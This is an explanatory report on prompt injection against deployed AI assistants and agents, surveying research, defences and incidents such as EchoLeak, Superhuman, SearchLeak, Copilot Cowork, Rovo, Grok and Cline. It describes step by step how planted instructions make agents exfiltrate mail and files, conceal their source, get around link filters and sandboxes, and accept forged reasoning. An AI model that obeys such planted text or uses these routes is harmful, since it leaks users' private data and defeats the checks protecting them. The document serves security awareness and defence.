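# Known security flaws in released AI products, and what their makers said about security

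## What is prompt injection, and why is it hard to remove?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to continue or answer whatever text it receives. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the product's developer. If a chatbot can only produce text, the result may be no worse than a silly answer. An agent, which is an LLM connected to tools so that it can read mail, browse the web, run code or spend money, can do more harm because a hijacked agent acts with whatever permissions its user gave it.

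Companies have offered such products to the public since 2023, and outsiders have been hijacking them for about as long. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) listed more than a dozen products from which researchers had shown they could extract users' data, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The makers fixed most of these leaks promptly, but the underlying weakness remained because it comes from the way language models take in text.

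### One stream of text

An LLM takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. The application around the model builds this sequence by joining text from several sources end to end. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first, followed by the user's request and then anything the product has fetched to answer it, such as a web page, an email or a file.

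Developers use special markers to label each part of a model's input as coming from the system, the user or a tool. They also train the model to rank the developer above the user and the user above anything a tool brings in. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions with no architectural separation behind them. A model learns to tend to respect them, but it can still fail to do so. In the paper's test, an attacking agent steered by a human researcher tried to extract a code that each model's system prompt instructed it to protect. The agent succeeded at least once on 296 of 363 models.

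That test used direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the product will fetch for someone else, and doesn't need to use the product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the recruiter sees an ordinary CV with a good score.

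A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to get a model to break its maker's rules, for instance to obtain a recipe for a drug. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues count jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. Willison keeps the terms apart because developers who think prompt injection means users coaxing embarrassing answers out of a chatbot tend to dismiss it as the model vendor's problem, even though indirect injection puts the developer's own customers at risk.

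Some leaks from AI products don't involve the model. A programming error can cause a cache, which stores copies of pages for reuse, to show one customer's page to another. A sharing button can put a private conversation at a public address, where search engines can find it. These leaks can happen on any website, and an engineer can stop them by correcting the code or changing the default setting. A prompt injection, by contrast, can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

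### Origins

OpenAI received a private report of prompt injection four months before the public learned of it. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble described the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and kept it confidential until 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an outside account, gives the same sequence, crediting Jon Cefalu with the report in May and Riley Goodside with making the attack public in September. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to disregard the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. A day later, Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022).

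In those examples the person typing was also the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They hid instructions in the text of a web page, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, open in the sidebar of the Edge browser, followed them. They also described two attacks that nobody had yet carried out on a large scale, but that developers of later email assistants could have known about in advance. In one, an assistant reads a hostile email, collects personal data and sends it on. In the other, the assistant copies the hostile text into the messages it writes, creating a worm that spreads from mailbox to mailbox.

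### How an email assistant leaks a mailbox

For example, a user might have an assistant that can search their mailbox and show formatted answers, including pictures. Every morning the user asks it for a summary of new mail.

1. The attacker sends the user an email. Part of it, perhaps in white letters on a white background, addresses the assistant. It directs the assistant to find the latest password-reset message and to finish the summary with a picture from a certain web address, adding the contents of that message to the end of the address.
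2. The user asks for the summary. The application fetches the new messages and puts their text into the model's input, after the request.
3. The model's next output is a search for the password-reset message. The application runs the search, since the user is entitled to search the mailbox, and adds the result to the input.
4. The model writes the summary. Its last line is an image reference, a scrap of code that states where a picture is stored. The reference names the attacker's server and then carries the stolen text, as though it were part of a file name.
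5. The user's screen displays the answer. To show a picture, an app has to request it from the server that holds it, and the request contains the full address. The attacker's server writes the address into its log.

The picture can be a single transparent pixel, so the user sees a normal summary. Security researchers call this kind of attack zero-click, because the victim did nothing beyond using the product. They call the last two steps exfiltration, which means sending private data to an attacker. An assistant can send data by loading a picture or, as Willison points out, by fetching a web page or offering a link that the user then clicks. A developer who had withheld the power to send email might have believed that this assistant could not send anything.

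The theft needs the three capabilities that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside. If the model cannot search the mailbox, the third step yields nothing worth stealing. If the model receives mail only from trusted senders, the hostile passage never enters its input, unless someone takes over a trusted account. If the product blocks pictures from unknown servers and every other outward route, the stolen text gets no further than the user's screen. Any one of these changes stops the theft, although the model still follows planted text as readily as before.

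Removing one part of the trifecta does not stop every kind of harm. An agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do damage without sending any data out, and a hostile email can still cause an assistant to write a false summary. The larger difficulty is commercial, because people want an email assistant to read their private mail, including mail from strangers, and reply to it. Removing any part of the trifecta therefore removes part of the product. Vendors have usually addressed the third part, the ability to send data out, by closing the specific route that a researcher reported.

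### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A badly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into its own SQL command. If the text includes characters that end the expected value and begin a new command, the database runs the new command, which may expose or destroy its contents.

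Programmers know how to prevent this. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine interprets the command before it handles the text, so the text can't change the command. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with the instructions in one slot and the material to work on in another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate slots, and that instructions planted in the second slot still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

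A database distinguishes commands, which it executes, from stored values, which it looks up. In the NCSC's post, David C argues that an LLM has no such distinction for a safeguard to enforce, because it uses everything in the prompt only to predict the next token. Marking a passage as data just adds more tokens to the prompt. The post concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

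David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but the post calls an LLM "inherently confusable", so the sensible question is how much harm the confusion can do. The government agency's post advises readers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can stop prompt injection, and says an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If SQL injection is a guide, improvement may also be slow. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases already sat behind a great many websites, and it took a decade of breaches to establish better defaults.

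### What the labels do inside the model

One objection to the NCSC's argument is that training might produce, in practice, the separation that the architecture lacks, if the model reliably recognized which label a passage carries. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* and found that models infer where a passage comes from largely by its style.

Their main experiment exploited the way recent models write out their reasoning in a labelled section before they answer, then act on its conclusions. The researchers had a second LLM forge such reasoning in the target model's style, concluding that a harmful request was permissible, and put the forgery in the user's message. They tested 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. The forgeries succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the bare requests and standard jailbreaks. An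 absurd justification, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as a plausible one.

The researchers then had an LLM rephrase each forgery, keeping its argument but removing the verbal habits of the model's own reasoning. The average success rate dropped from 61% to 10%, although both versions were labeled as part of the user's message.

That result strictly concerns jailbreaks, because the forged reasoning was in the user's own message. The researchers tested indirect injection separately by asking an agent to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command worked in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model but one, and adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

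They also trained a classifier on the models' internal activity, using identical passages under different labels so that it could learn only the effect of the label. When text was written like a user's message but labelled as tool output, the classifier put the probability that it was user text at 76 to 88%. In 1,000 further attempts to make an agent upload the file, the success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least strongly as the user's to 70% when it registered most strongly. Ye and colleagues took these internal measurements on four mid-sized models, so the largest commercial systems might distinguish the roles better.

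If models learn to recognize what attacks look like but not to identify the source of the text, that would help explain why a model can resist every known prompt injection attack and then fail against a new one.

### Five kinds of defence

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) groups defences by whether they act on the model, through the user, or in the software around both. The distinction matters because ordinary software can make an outcome impossible, while a defence that depends on a model's judgement can only make it less likely.

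Training makes prompt injection considerably less likely to succeed. When Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and extract its secrets, 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts, which failed. Willison, who reported the contest, took it as a sign that the laboratories' training works, but he still advised against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage. A more persistent or skilful attacker may find wording that succeeds.

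A classifier, or filter, is a second program, often a language model itself, that screens what the agent reads or what it is about to do. The attacker then has to fool both systems. Vendors advertise these filters by the percentage of attacks they catch, but Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even 99% is not good enough, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through. Some hostile text also contains nothing a filter could detect. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, where an attacker's entry looks like any other. Filters can also remove harmless text, and two of the filters tested in *AutoDojo* removed so much of it that agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

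Filters with fixed rules are more dependable within a narrow range. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) protected secrets in a system prompt by blocking any reply that repeated parts of it. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. But they also detected leaks by searching replies for the same strings, so a secret spelled backwards would have passed the filter and been counted as safe. Most of the team work for Swept AI, whose product the paper recommends.

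Users get tired of being asked to approve each sensitive step, so approval gives them less control in practice than it does on paper. Anthropic ran a study in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, Claude Code, and a permission request in each session contained a plainly dangerous command. By Willison's account, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's classifier would have blocked 89%, according to a figure the company published when it made the classifier the default. Approval also covers only the steps for which a product requests it, and hardly any product would ask before displaying a picture.

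A sandbox uses ordinary software to limit which files and networks a program can reach, and no wording in an email can change those limits. Unless the sandbox itself has a fault, an agent cannot leak a folder of passwords that lies outside it or send data to a server that the network rules don't allow. But a sandbox does not separate legitimate from malicious traffic on the routes it leaves open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the obvious example of a hijacked agent that is allowed to send mail and puts stolen data in a plausible email. Ayush Paul found a less obvious route in Claude's page-fetching tool, which rejected addresses the model had made up but followed links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could offer one link for each letter of the alphabet and work out the user's name from the links the agent opened, until Anthropic closed the gap.

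The fifth kind of defence arranges the system so that untrusted text never reaches the part that decides what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a strict rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In a simple version, the agent fixes its list of steps before reading any untrusted text. For example, an agent asked to send today's schedule to the boss commits to reading the calendar and writing one email to one address. A hostile calendar entry can still corrupt the email's text, but it can't add a recipient.

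Many requests do not allow such a plan, because the recipient's address is in the untrusted material. In 2023, Willison proposed a design with two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools, and returns its findings in a form that the privileged model can pass along without reading. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich found a flaw in this design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A hostile line in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model then sends the document there without reading the address.

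In 2025 they proposed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". As Willison describes it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program line by line and records where each value came from and who may see it. The address extracted from the notes is therefore marked as coming from an untrusted source. When the program reaches the line that sends the document, the interpreter checks a written policy. The policy might, for example, allow documents to be sent without asking the user only if the address is known. Otherwise, the interpreter stops and asks. No language model takes part in that check, so an attacker can't use injected instructions to persuade a model to approve the action.

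Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues compared, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and that it completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The exact numbers deserve some caution because SecureClaw is a rival system, which completed 59 of the 97, and its developers ran CaMeL's code through an adapter. However, the independent test by Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL blocked attacks well and completed fewer tasks.

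The guarantee also covers only what the policies cover. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attackers planted false data instead of instructions, and 23.1% of their attempts succeeded against CaMeL in its normal setting. A stricter setting, which also tracks how untrusted data indirectly influences what the program does, reduced the figure to zero. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and update the policies, and also respond to requests for approval, which people learn to grant without scrutiny. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with the current class of language models, so they recommend building agents that can do less.

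## What has gone wrong in products on the market?

Most public knowledge of prompt injection in commercial products comes from security researchers who attack a test account, report the flaw to the maker and later publish it. Such a demonstration proves that a theft was possible but does not show that one took place. Only a few of the cases below involve criminals, and in the largest of those it is doubtful that anyone had to fool the model.

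### EchoLeak: stealing files with one email

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs, answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that employee is allowed to open. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal from that material by sending the employee a single email. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' publications. The attack got around all three defences Microsoft had installed against this kind of theft.

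1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier that screened text for such instructions, so the attacker words them as an ordinary business request to the person receiving the email. The classifier misses them.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant, which includes both confidential documents and the attacker's email, and joins it into one input.
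3. Following the planted text, Copilot picks out sensitive details and writes them into a web address on the attacker's server. The planted text also directs it not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer points the employee to the source.
4. A filter deletes outside links from Copilot's answers. However, the formatting language that Copilot writes in has two notations for a link, and the filter recognises only one of them.
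5. The attacker has Copilot present the address as a picture, because a browser loads pictures without a click. The browser will load them only from a list of approved sites, and the attacker's server is not on the list. A Microsoft Teams service is, and it will fetch any address it receives in order to build a preview. The browser therefore sends its request to Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server with the stolen details in the address.

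The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken picture. Aim Security rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. When the flaw became public on 11 June 2025, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

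Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in use. "Weaponized" is a strong word, since the attack's only known use was Aim Labs' own test. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a closely related earlier attack on the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which a hostile email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. The earlier attack worked only if the user clicked the link, while EchoLeak needed no click.

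### Approved sites that pass data on

A list of approved sites protects users only if none of those sites lets a stranger use it to collect data. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed its pages to load pictures from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. The owner of a form can create a web address that submits a completed answer as soon as anything opens it.

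PromptArmor, a company that monitors AI suppliers for corporate customers, combined these two facts in an attack described in its *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. A user asks for a summary of recent mail, and one of the messages contains planted text. The text leads the assistant to copy the other messages into the web address of the attacker's form and display that address as a picture. When the user's browser tries to load the picture, it submits the emails to the form. The user doesn't have to open the hostile message. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails, and PromptArmor also extracted several sensitive emails in full.

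PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. PromptArmor ranks this response among the best it has seen. Repairs to related flaws took until 11 January 2026. One of these flaws let the assistant open any web address while searching for information, so an attacker could get data out without relying on Google.

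PromptArmor published its account on 12 January. In April it found that an attacker could use the same combination of a picture and a Google Form to steal emails through Codex, an OpenAI agent. PromptArmor (2026) reported the flaw to OpenAI on 21 April, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis in June 2026, describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. It uses the search engine Bing the way EchoLeak used Teams. The attacker sends the victim a link to the search page, on Microsoft's own domain, with search terms already filled in. Copilot also treats those terms as instructions, so the attacker can use them to make it find an email and put the subject line into the address of a picture.

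Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any such code in an answer into harmless plain text. But it took effect only once the answer was complete, and the browser requested the picture while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list. Bing's image search then fetched the picture from the attacker's server, which sent the subject line to that server. Subject lines often contain one-time security codes, which a thief can use to get into other accounts. The attack could also reach calendars and company files.

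Microsoft fixed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) and rated it critical, its highest grade. But on the industry's ten-point scale, Microsoft scored it 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A 6.5 is only medium on that scale. Severity ratings for these flaws therefore depend a good deal on who assigns them and by which method, so comparing EchoLeak's 9.3 with SearchLeak's 6.5 would be unreliable.

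### Agents that can send, fetch and run code

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork carries out tasks in a user's mail, files and chats, with that user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting a Teams message. PromptArmor found that it doesn't ask before sending messages to the user, and that users have no setting to change this. These messages can still be harmful, because they can contain images that load from an outside server when the user opens them.

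PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack that starts with a skill, a file of instructions that a user adds to an agent to teach it a task. Five of the skill's 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for recent documents, hid them in the addresses of pictures, and sent them to the user in a Teams message. Anyone with such a link can download the file, so the attacker could take whole documents once the user opened the message.

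The attack worked in all five trials, which are too few to estimate a success rate. A more capable model gave no protection here. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 selected, Cowork searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents than on its automatic setting. PromptArmor described the problem as a design risk rather than a particular bug, and advised companies to restrict what their employees' accounts can access. Willison, who wrote about the finding on 26 May 2026, calls preventing this kind of theft the biggest continuing challenge in designing agents. PromptArmor had already demonstrated file theft from Anthropic's rival product in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, two days after that product's release.

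Cowork also had a flaw in its sandbox, which was supposed to keep the agent's code off the internet. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* (2026) traces the flaw to a service outside the sandbox that copies files in and out. The service would contact any address given by a program inside. A malicious script bundled with a skill could use the service to collect commands from an attacker and send back the results, including emails and SharePoint files. The script kept running after the user pressed stop. Training a model to ignore planted instructions would not reliably prevent this attack, because the agent only has to run a script that came with a skill the user chose.

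Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, could be tricked into leaking customers' data. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack in which a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some work tickets. Rovo gathers tickets and internal pages, adds their contents to an attacker's web address and opens it. An administrator can turn off web search for a whole organisation, and customers could reasonably have believed that this prevented the leak, but Rovo kept its tool for opening web addresses and the attack still worked.

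PromptArmor calls the attack on Rovo zero-click. The Hacker News (2026), in an August report, objects that the victim has to give Rovo the poisoned file and make a request. Both descriptions are defensible, since uploading a file is ordinary use of the product. Unlike an attacker using EchoLeak, who can email anyone, this attacker has to wait for someone to pick up the file. PromptArmor adds that hostile text could also arrive in a customer's support ticket, which would make the attack much more like EchoLeak.

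Varonis separately found that a link could start Rovo with an attacker's instructions already loaded, much as in SearchLeak. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July 2026 and paid a bounty of $6,000. The Hacker News could not confirm that the fix also blocked attacks made through uploaded files.

*Grok chat history leak* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, reports that a user only had to ask the Grok chatbot to summarise a hostile web page for their conversations to be at risk. The page could hide instructions from Grok's filters and make the chatbot send the conversations to an attacker. Adversa AI told Grok's developer, xAI, about the flaw in June and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) also reported that the flaw was still open when the article was published. Grok had leaked chats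 before, and *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, on the blog Embrace The Red, reports that xAI closed a report of an earlier flaw while the attack still worked.

| Flaw | What the victim did | Reported to the maker | Fixed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Asked a question about work | January 2025 | May 2025 | Reddy and Gujral |
| Superhuman | Asked for a summary of mail | 5 December 2025 | 8 December 2025 to 11 January 2026 | PromptArmor |
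| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Clicked a link | No date given | By 15 June 2026 | Varonis |
| Copilot Cowork, messages to the user | Added a skill and opened a message | Published in May 2026 as a design risk | No fix stated | PromptArmor |
| Copilot Cowork, sandbox | Used a skill found online | 24 June 2026 | 19 August 2026 | PromptArmor |
| Rovo, uploaded file | Uploaded a file and made a request | 23 May 2026 | Still open on 5 August 2026 | The Hacker News |
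| Grok chat histories | Asked for a summary of a page | June 2026 | Still open on 19 August 2026 | Adversa AI |

These accounts describe researchers' tests, not thefts from customers. Nearly all come from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to stress the danger. But Microsoft, Superhuman and OpenAI made repairs, which is good evidence that the flaws were real.

### A support chatbot that gave away accounts

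In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords. On 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that people were using the assistant to steal Instagram accounts. In one video, the thief gives the assistant the name of someone else's account and asks it to link a new email address. The request contains no hidden text or elaborate deception.

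Instructions had spread on Telegram over the preceding weekend. Attackers briefly posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported. Other hackers advertised stolen account names for sale, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

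Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the official figure as 20,225 people and dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Thieves could therefore use the method for more than six weeks before Meta noticed. The figure probably overstates the number of thefts somewhat. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the company's figure of 37 people in that state as an upper bound, because some owners may have reset their own passwords through the tool. The same presumably applies to the national total. The count covers only accounts without two-factor authentication, since a new password alone did not open the others.

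Meta denies in its letter that the AI was at fault. It says that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a separate piece of code had a bug and did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. The system then sent the reset link to whatever address the person had typed. If Meta's explanation is correct, the takeovers were not prompt injection, because nobody had to override the chatbot's instructions, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have allowed them too.

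The explanation is consistent with how little effort the thieves needed, but the product was still flawed, and it matters little to the victims which component failed. Meta connected a chatbot that anyone could message to a function that changes who controls an account, and the check between them did not work. Meta's remedy also supports the case for enforcing limits in ordinary software. The company promised to repair the check before relaunching the tool, so that a reset to a stranger's address will fail regardless of the chatbot's output.

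The date the thefts stopped is less certain. Meta says it disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, and a spokesman said on the Monday that the company had fixed the problem. On the Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts, though some may have lost them earlier and only then noticed. Members of the Telegram channels also claimed that the method still worked. The Next Web relays these reports from TechCrunch without independent confirmation.

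### Cline: a warning that went unanswered

Attackers hijacked an AI agent that the developers of Cline, a widely used coding agent, had set up for their own use. On 21 December 2025 the developers connected Anthropic's Claude to their project's page on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report there. Claude read each report and wrote a first response, and it could also run commands.

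Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit that arrangement. The title of each report went directly into Claude's input, so an attacker could write a title that led Claude to install and run the attacker's program. That program could not reach the keys Cline uses to publish new versions, but it could alter a store of reusable files that Cline's nightly publishing job also used. When the job next ran, it would load the altered files and expose the keys to the attacker. The attacker could then send their own update to Cline's users, many of whom had automatic updates switched on.

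Khan, a security researcher, reported this privately on 1 January 2026. He wrote again to Cline's security address and to a developer, and tried to reach the chief executive on X. None gave him a substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable system the same day. Cline also began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working keys. Khan passed the message on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the keys.

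On 17 February someone used the remaining key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who had asked only for Cline. The altered version was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). That count may include downloads by automated systems, so it doesn't show how many people were affected.

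The damage was slight compared with what an attacker could have done with the key. A researcher at the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact low in The Hacker News (2026), because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the installation did not start it. Cline says its extensions for code editors, which have far more users, were never affected. It admitted to Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable" and that he had been right about the keys.

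Khan could not prove that the thief had used the flaw he reported, but he thought it the most obvious route and had found signs of tampering dating from 31 January. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker came across Khan's test code in public before Khan published his findings, then used the prompt injection to steal the keys. If so, this is a documented case of an attacker hijacking a model and reaching a company's customers through it, although the customers never interacted with the model.

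### Exposure without an attack on the model

Some of the largest known exposures of AI users' data came from ordinary bugs and careless default settings. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

Sharing features exposed much more text. When a Grok user pressed the share button, xAI's site created a public page for the conversation that search engines could index. Fortune (2025) found business details and at least one password among the conversations that Google had indexed. Asia Business Daily reports that Forbes counted more than 370,000 of them, and that users received no warning when they pressed the button. ChatGPT conversations had appeared in search results shortly before. Those users had ticked a box to make a shared chat discoverable, and OpenAI withdrew the option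 when it became clear that many had not understood it.

Coding agents create another security risk because they work with a company's source code. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was uploading much more of its customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the uploads seemed to stop soon after the findings were published, without users installing anything, and that the company promised to delete the data. Deletion doesn't fully undo such an exposure, because code often contains passwords and access keys, and customers whose keys were uploaded might still have to replace them.

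These incidents and the Instagram takeovers affected more people than any known use of hidden instructions by researchers or criminals.

### How much crime has there been?

Prompt injection has few confirmed victims. On 1 May 2026, Darktrace put the number at only a handful in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026). Its estimate is more credible because Darktrace sells protection against email attacks and so has no motive to understate the threat. The Cline theft is one of the confirmed cases if the later investigation is right about how it happened. The Instagram takeovers are a much larger crime, but by Meta's account they were not prompt injection. None of the leaks demonstrated in Copilot, Superhuman, Rovo or Grok has led to a publicly confirmed large loss.

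The low count could mean that criminals seldom try to exploit these flaws. A fake login page is easy to make and works against people who have never used an AI assistant, while EchoLeak took specialists to build and stopped working as soon as Microsoft changed its servers. Researchers have also found many of these flaws early enough for the makers to fix them before the details became public.

It could equally mean that victims don't know they were attacked. An employee whose data was stolen through EchoLeak would have seen an answer that never mentioned the hostile email, and the request carrying the data would have gone to a Microsoft service. Rovo's users could reopen the conversation and find sensible suggestions about their tickets, with no trace of the theft. In the Copilot Cowork attack, the log of the agent's actions did not display the harmful part of the message. A company that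 later discovered its documents had been stolen would have little reason to suspect its assistant, and might blame a stolen password.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on makers to say whether anyone has exploited a flaw, because the makers hold the records that might reveal an attack. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is better evidence than silence, but nobody outside the company can readily check it. The Hacker News similarly notes that neither research report on Rovo mentions or rules out an attack on a real organisation.

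The crimes that came to light left visible signs. The Instagram thieves defaced famous accounts and locked the owners out, and whoever altered Cline's program left new software on people's computers. Even so, Meta took 44 days to discover the attacks on its users. Someone who copied a mailbox and changed nothing would be much harder to notice.

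## What did developers know when they released?

Developers knew different amounts about their products' weaknesses at release, and the public evidence falls into three grades of seriousness. The lowest is general knowledge, where the company knew that planted text could hijack this kind of product. Next is a documented weakness, where the company's own tests, support pages or lists of known issues recorded that this particular product was exposed. The highest is a reported flaw, where someone had told the company about a specific attack and the company then released a product that was still vulnerable to it.

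Prompt injection became public in September 2022, so the developers of any product built on a language model since then could have known about the general risk. Public knowledge of the attacks also became more specific over time. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs at Embrace The Red, published a report a day on flaws in AI products. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarised the first fifteen, which covered products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Willison wrote that stealing data through an image's URL was by then a classic attack that had worked on dozens of earlier systems. Superhuman was still vulnerable to it that December. The public accounts don't show that Superhuman knew about its own flaw, but its developers could have read about the method in many earlier reports.

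Companies publish some of what they know about weaknesses in their products. Anthropic, for example, published the rate at which attacks succeeded against its Chrome extension. Other records stay inside the company, and outsiders learn of them by chance. When Ayush Paul reported the leak through Claude's page-fetching tool, Anthropic declined to pay a bounty because it had already found the flaw itself, according to Willison. Anthropic therefore knew of the flaw while customers were using the product, but Willison doesn't say when it found the flaw, so it is unclear whether Anthropic knew at release.

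Khan's warning reached Cline eleven days after Cline had set up its agent, so Cline failed in how it responded, not in deciding to release. Meta, by its own account, discovered the abuse of its support assistant only after thieves had been using it for weeks.

### ChatGPT plugins and custom GPTs

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Plugins connected the chatbot to outside services, so that it could read web pages or book a table. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that its testers had found ways that plugins, if released without safeguards, could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email.

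In April, Rehberger told OpenAI that planted text could make ChatGPT leak a conversation through the web address of an image. OpenAI opened plugins to all paying subscribers in May without fixing the flaw. In November it introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that subscribers can build with their own instructions and files and then share. OpenAI assured users that builders would not see their chats, but the flaw remained, and Rehberger showed that a malicious builder could use it to collect whatever people typed. Custom GPTs are an early example of a new product released with a flaw that had already been reported, in this case seven months before.

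OpenAI began checking the addresses of pictures in December 2023, but the fix was partial. In August 2025 Rehberger published a way around it that depended on the list of sites from which ChatGPT would load pictures. Willison explains that the list included a Microsoft storage service where anyone can rent space and read the log of incoming requests.

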